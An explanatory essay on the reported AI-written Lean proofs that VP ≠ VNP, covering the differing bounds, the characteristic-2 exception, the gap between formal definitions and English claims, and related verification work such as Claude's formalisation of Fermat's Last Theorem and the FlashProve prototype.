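On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that both companies published Lean versions, and that Anthropic's version passed three independently written checkers.

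The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13 × 13 grid, both involve more than six billion products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mathematicians have shortcuts for the determinant, but the new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, in the sense that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid, *n*.

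Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. Anthropic's is at least exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *c*, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound grows faster than every polynomial because *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), and *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) exceeds *k* log *n* once (log *n*)^(1/3) exceeds *k*/*c*, which happens eventually for any *k*. The same argument works for OpenAI's bound with 1/4 in place of 1/3. The two companies therefore proved different theorems, but most people report both with the same English sentence.

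"The permanent has no efficient shortcut" is also broader than what they proved. Aaronson notes that the bounds hold over every field except those of characteristic 2. A field is a number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and characteristic 2 means that 1 + 1 = 0. Subtracting is then the same as adding, so *ad* − *bc* equals *ad* + *bc*, and the permanent equals the determinant, which does have an efficient shortcut. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Anthropic's proof covers all fields for a different quantity, the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. Someone who knows only the English sentence about the permanent could wrongly apply it to fields of characteristic 2, even though every step in Lean is correct.

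The formal statement can also be much weaker than the English one. Suppose a file defined a "circuit" as a calculation that uses only additions. No such circuit can calculate *ad* + *bc*, which needs multiplication, so a short proof would show that the permanent has no small circuits. Lean would certify the proof, and the theorem would look right to someone who read only its last line. According to NDTV, Anthropic warns in its own documentation that the check doesn't establish that the formal statements capture everything in the paper. Somebody has to read the definitions of "circuit", "size", "field" and "permanent" and compare them with what mathematicians mean by those words.

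Possible-worlds semantics doesn't help with that comparison, because the theorem about circuits that only add and Valiant's conjecture are both necessary truths and so count as the same proposition. Quine's standard for a paraphrase doesn't help either if it requires only the same truth value, since both are true. The reader has to compare the two statements part by part, which is closer to treating propositions as structured. A Quinean can compare the words of the two sentences in the same way, but needs a standard for when a definition in Lean matches an English word.

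How much a person must read to check what a formal proof establishes depends more on the definitions in the final statement than on the length of the proof. In September 2026 Anthropic described how Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem over eleven days. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's, and proved them. An intermediate statement that doesn't mean what its name suggests doesn't undermine the theorem, because the kernel still checks that the whole chain leads to the final line. That line uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a student could confirm that it matches the English. Valiant's conjecture needs many more definitions. kv.by puts Anthropic's formal proof at about 73,000 lines, but a person needs to check the meaning of only the lines that state the theorem and define its terms.

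When a formal statement describes software, the code has to match too. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and that its developers don't promise that all three match. They wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two gave the same result on every test proof. They supply a visualizer for comparing the Lean statements with the paper, but a person still has to read the statements.
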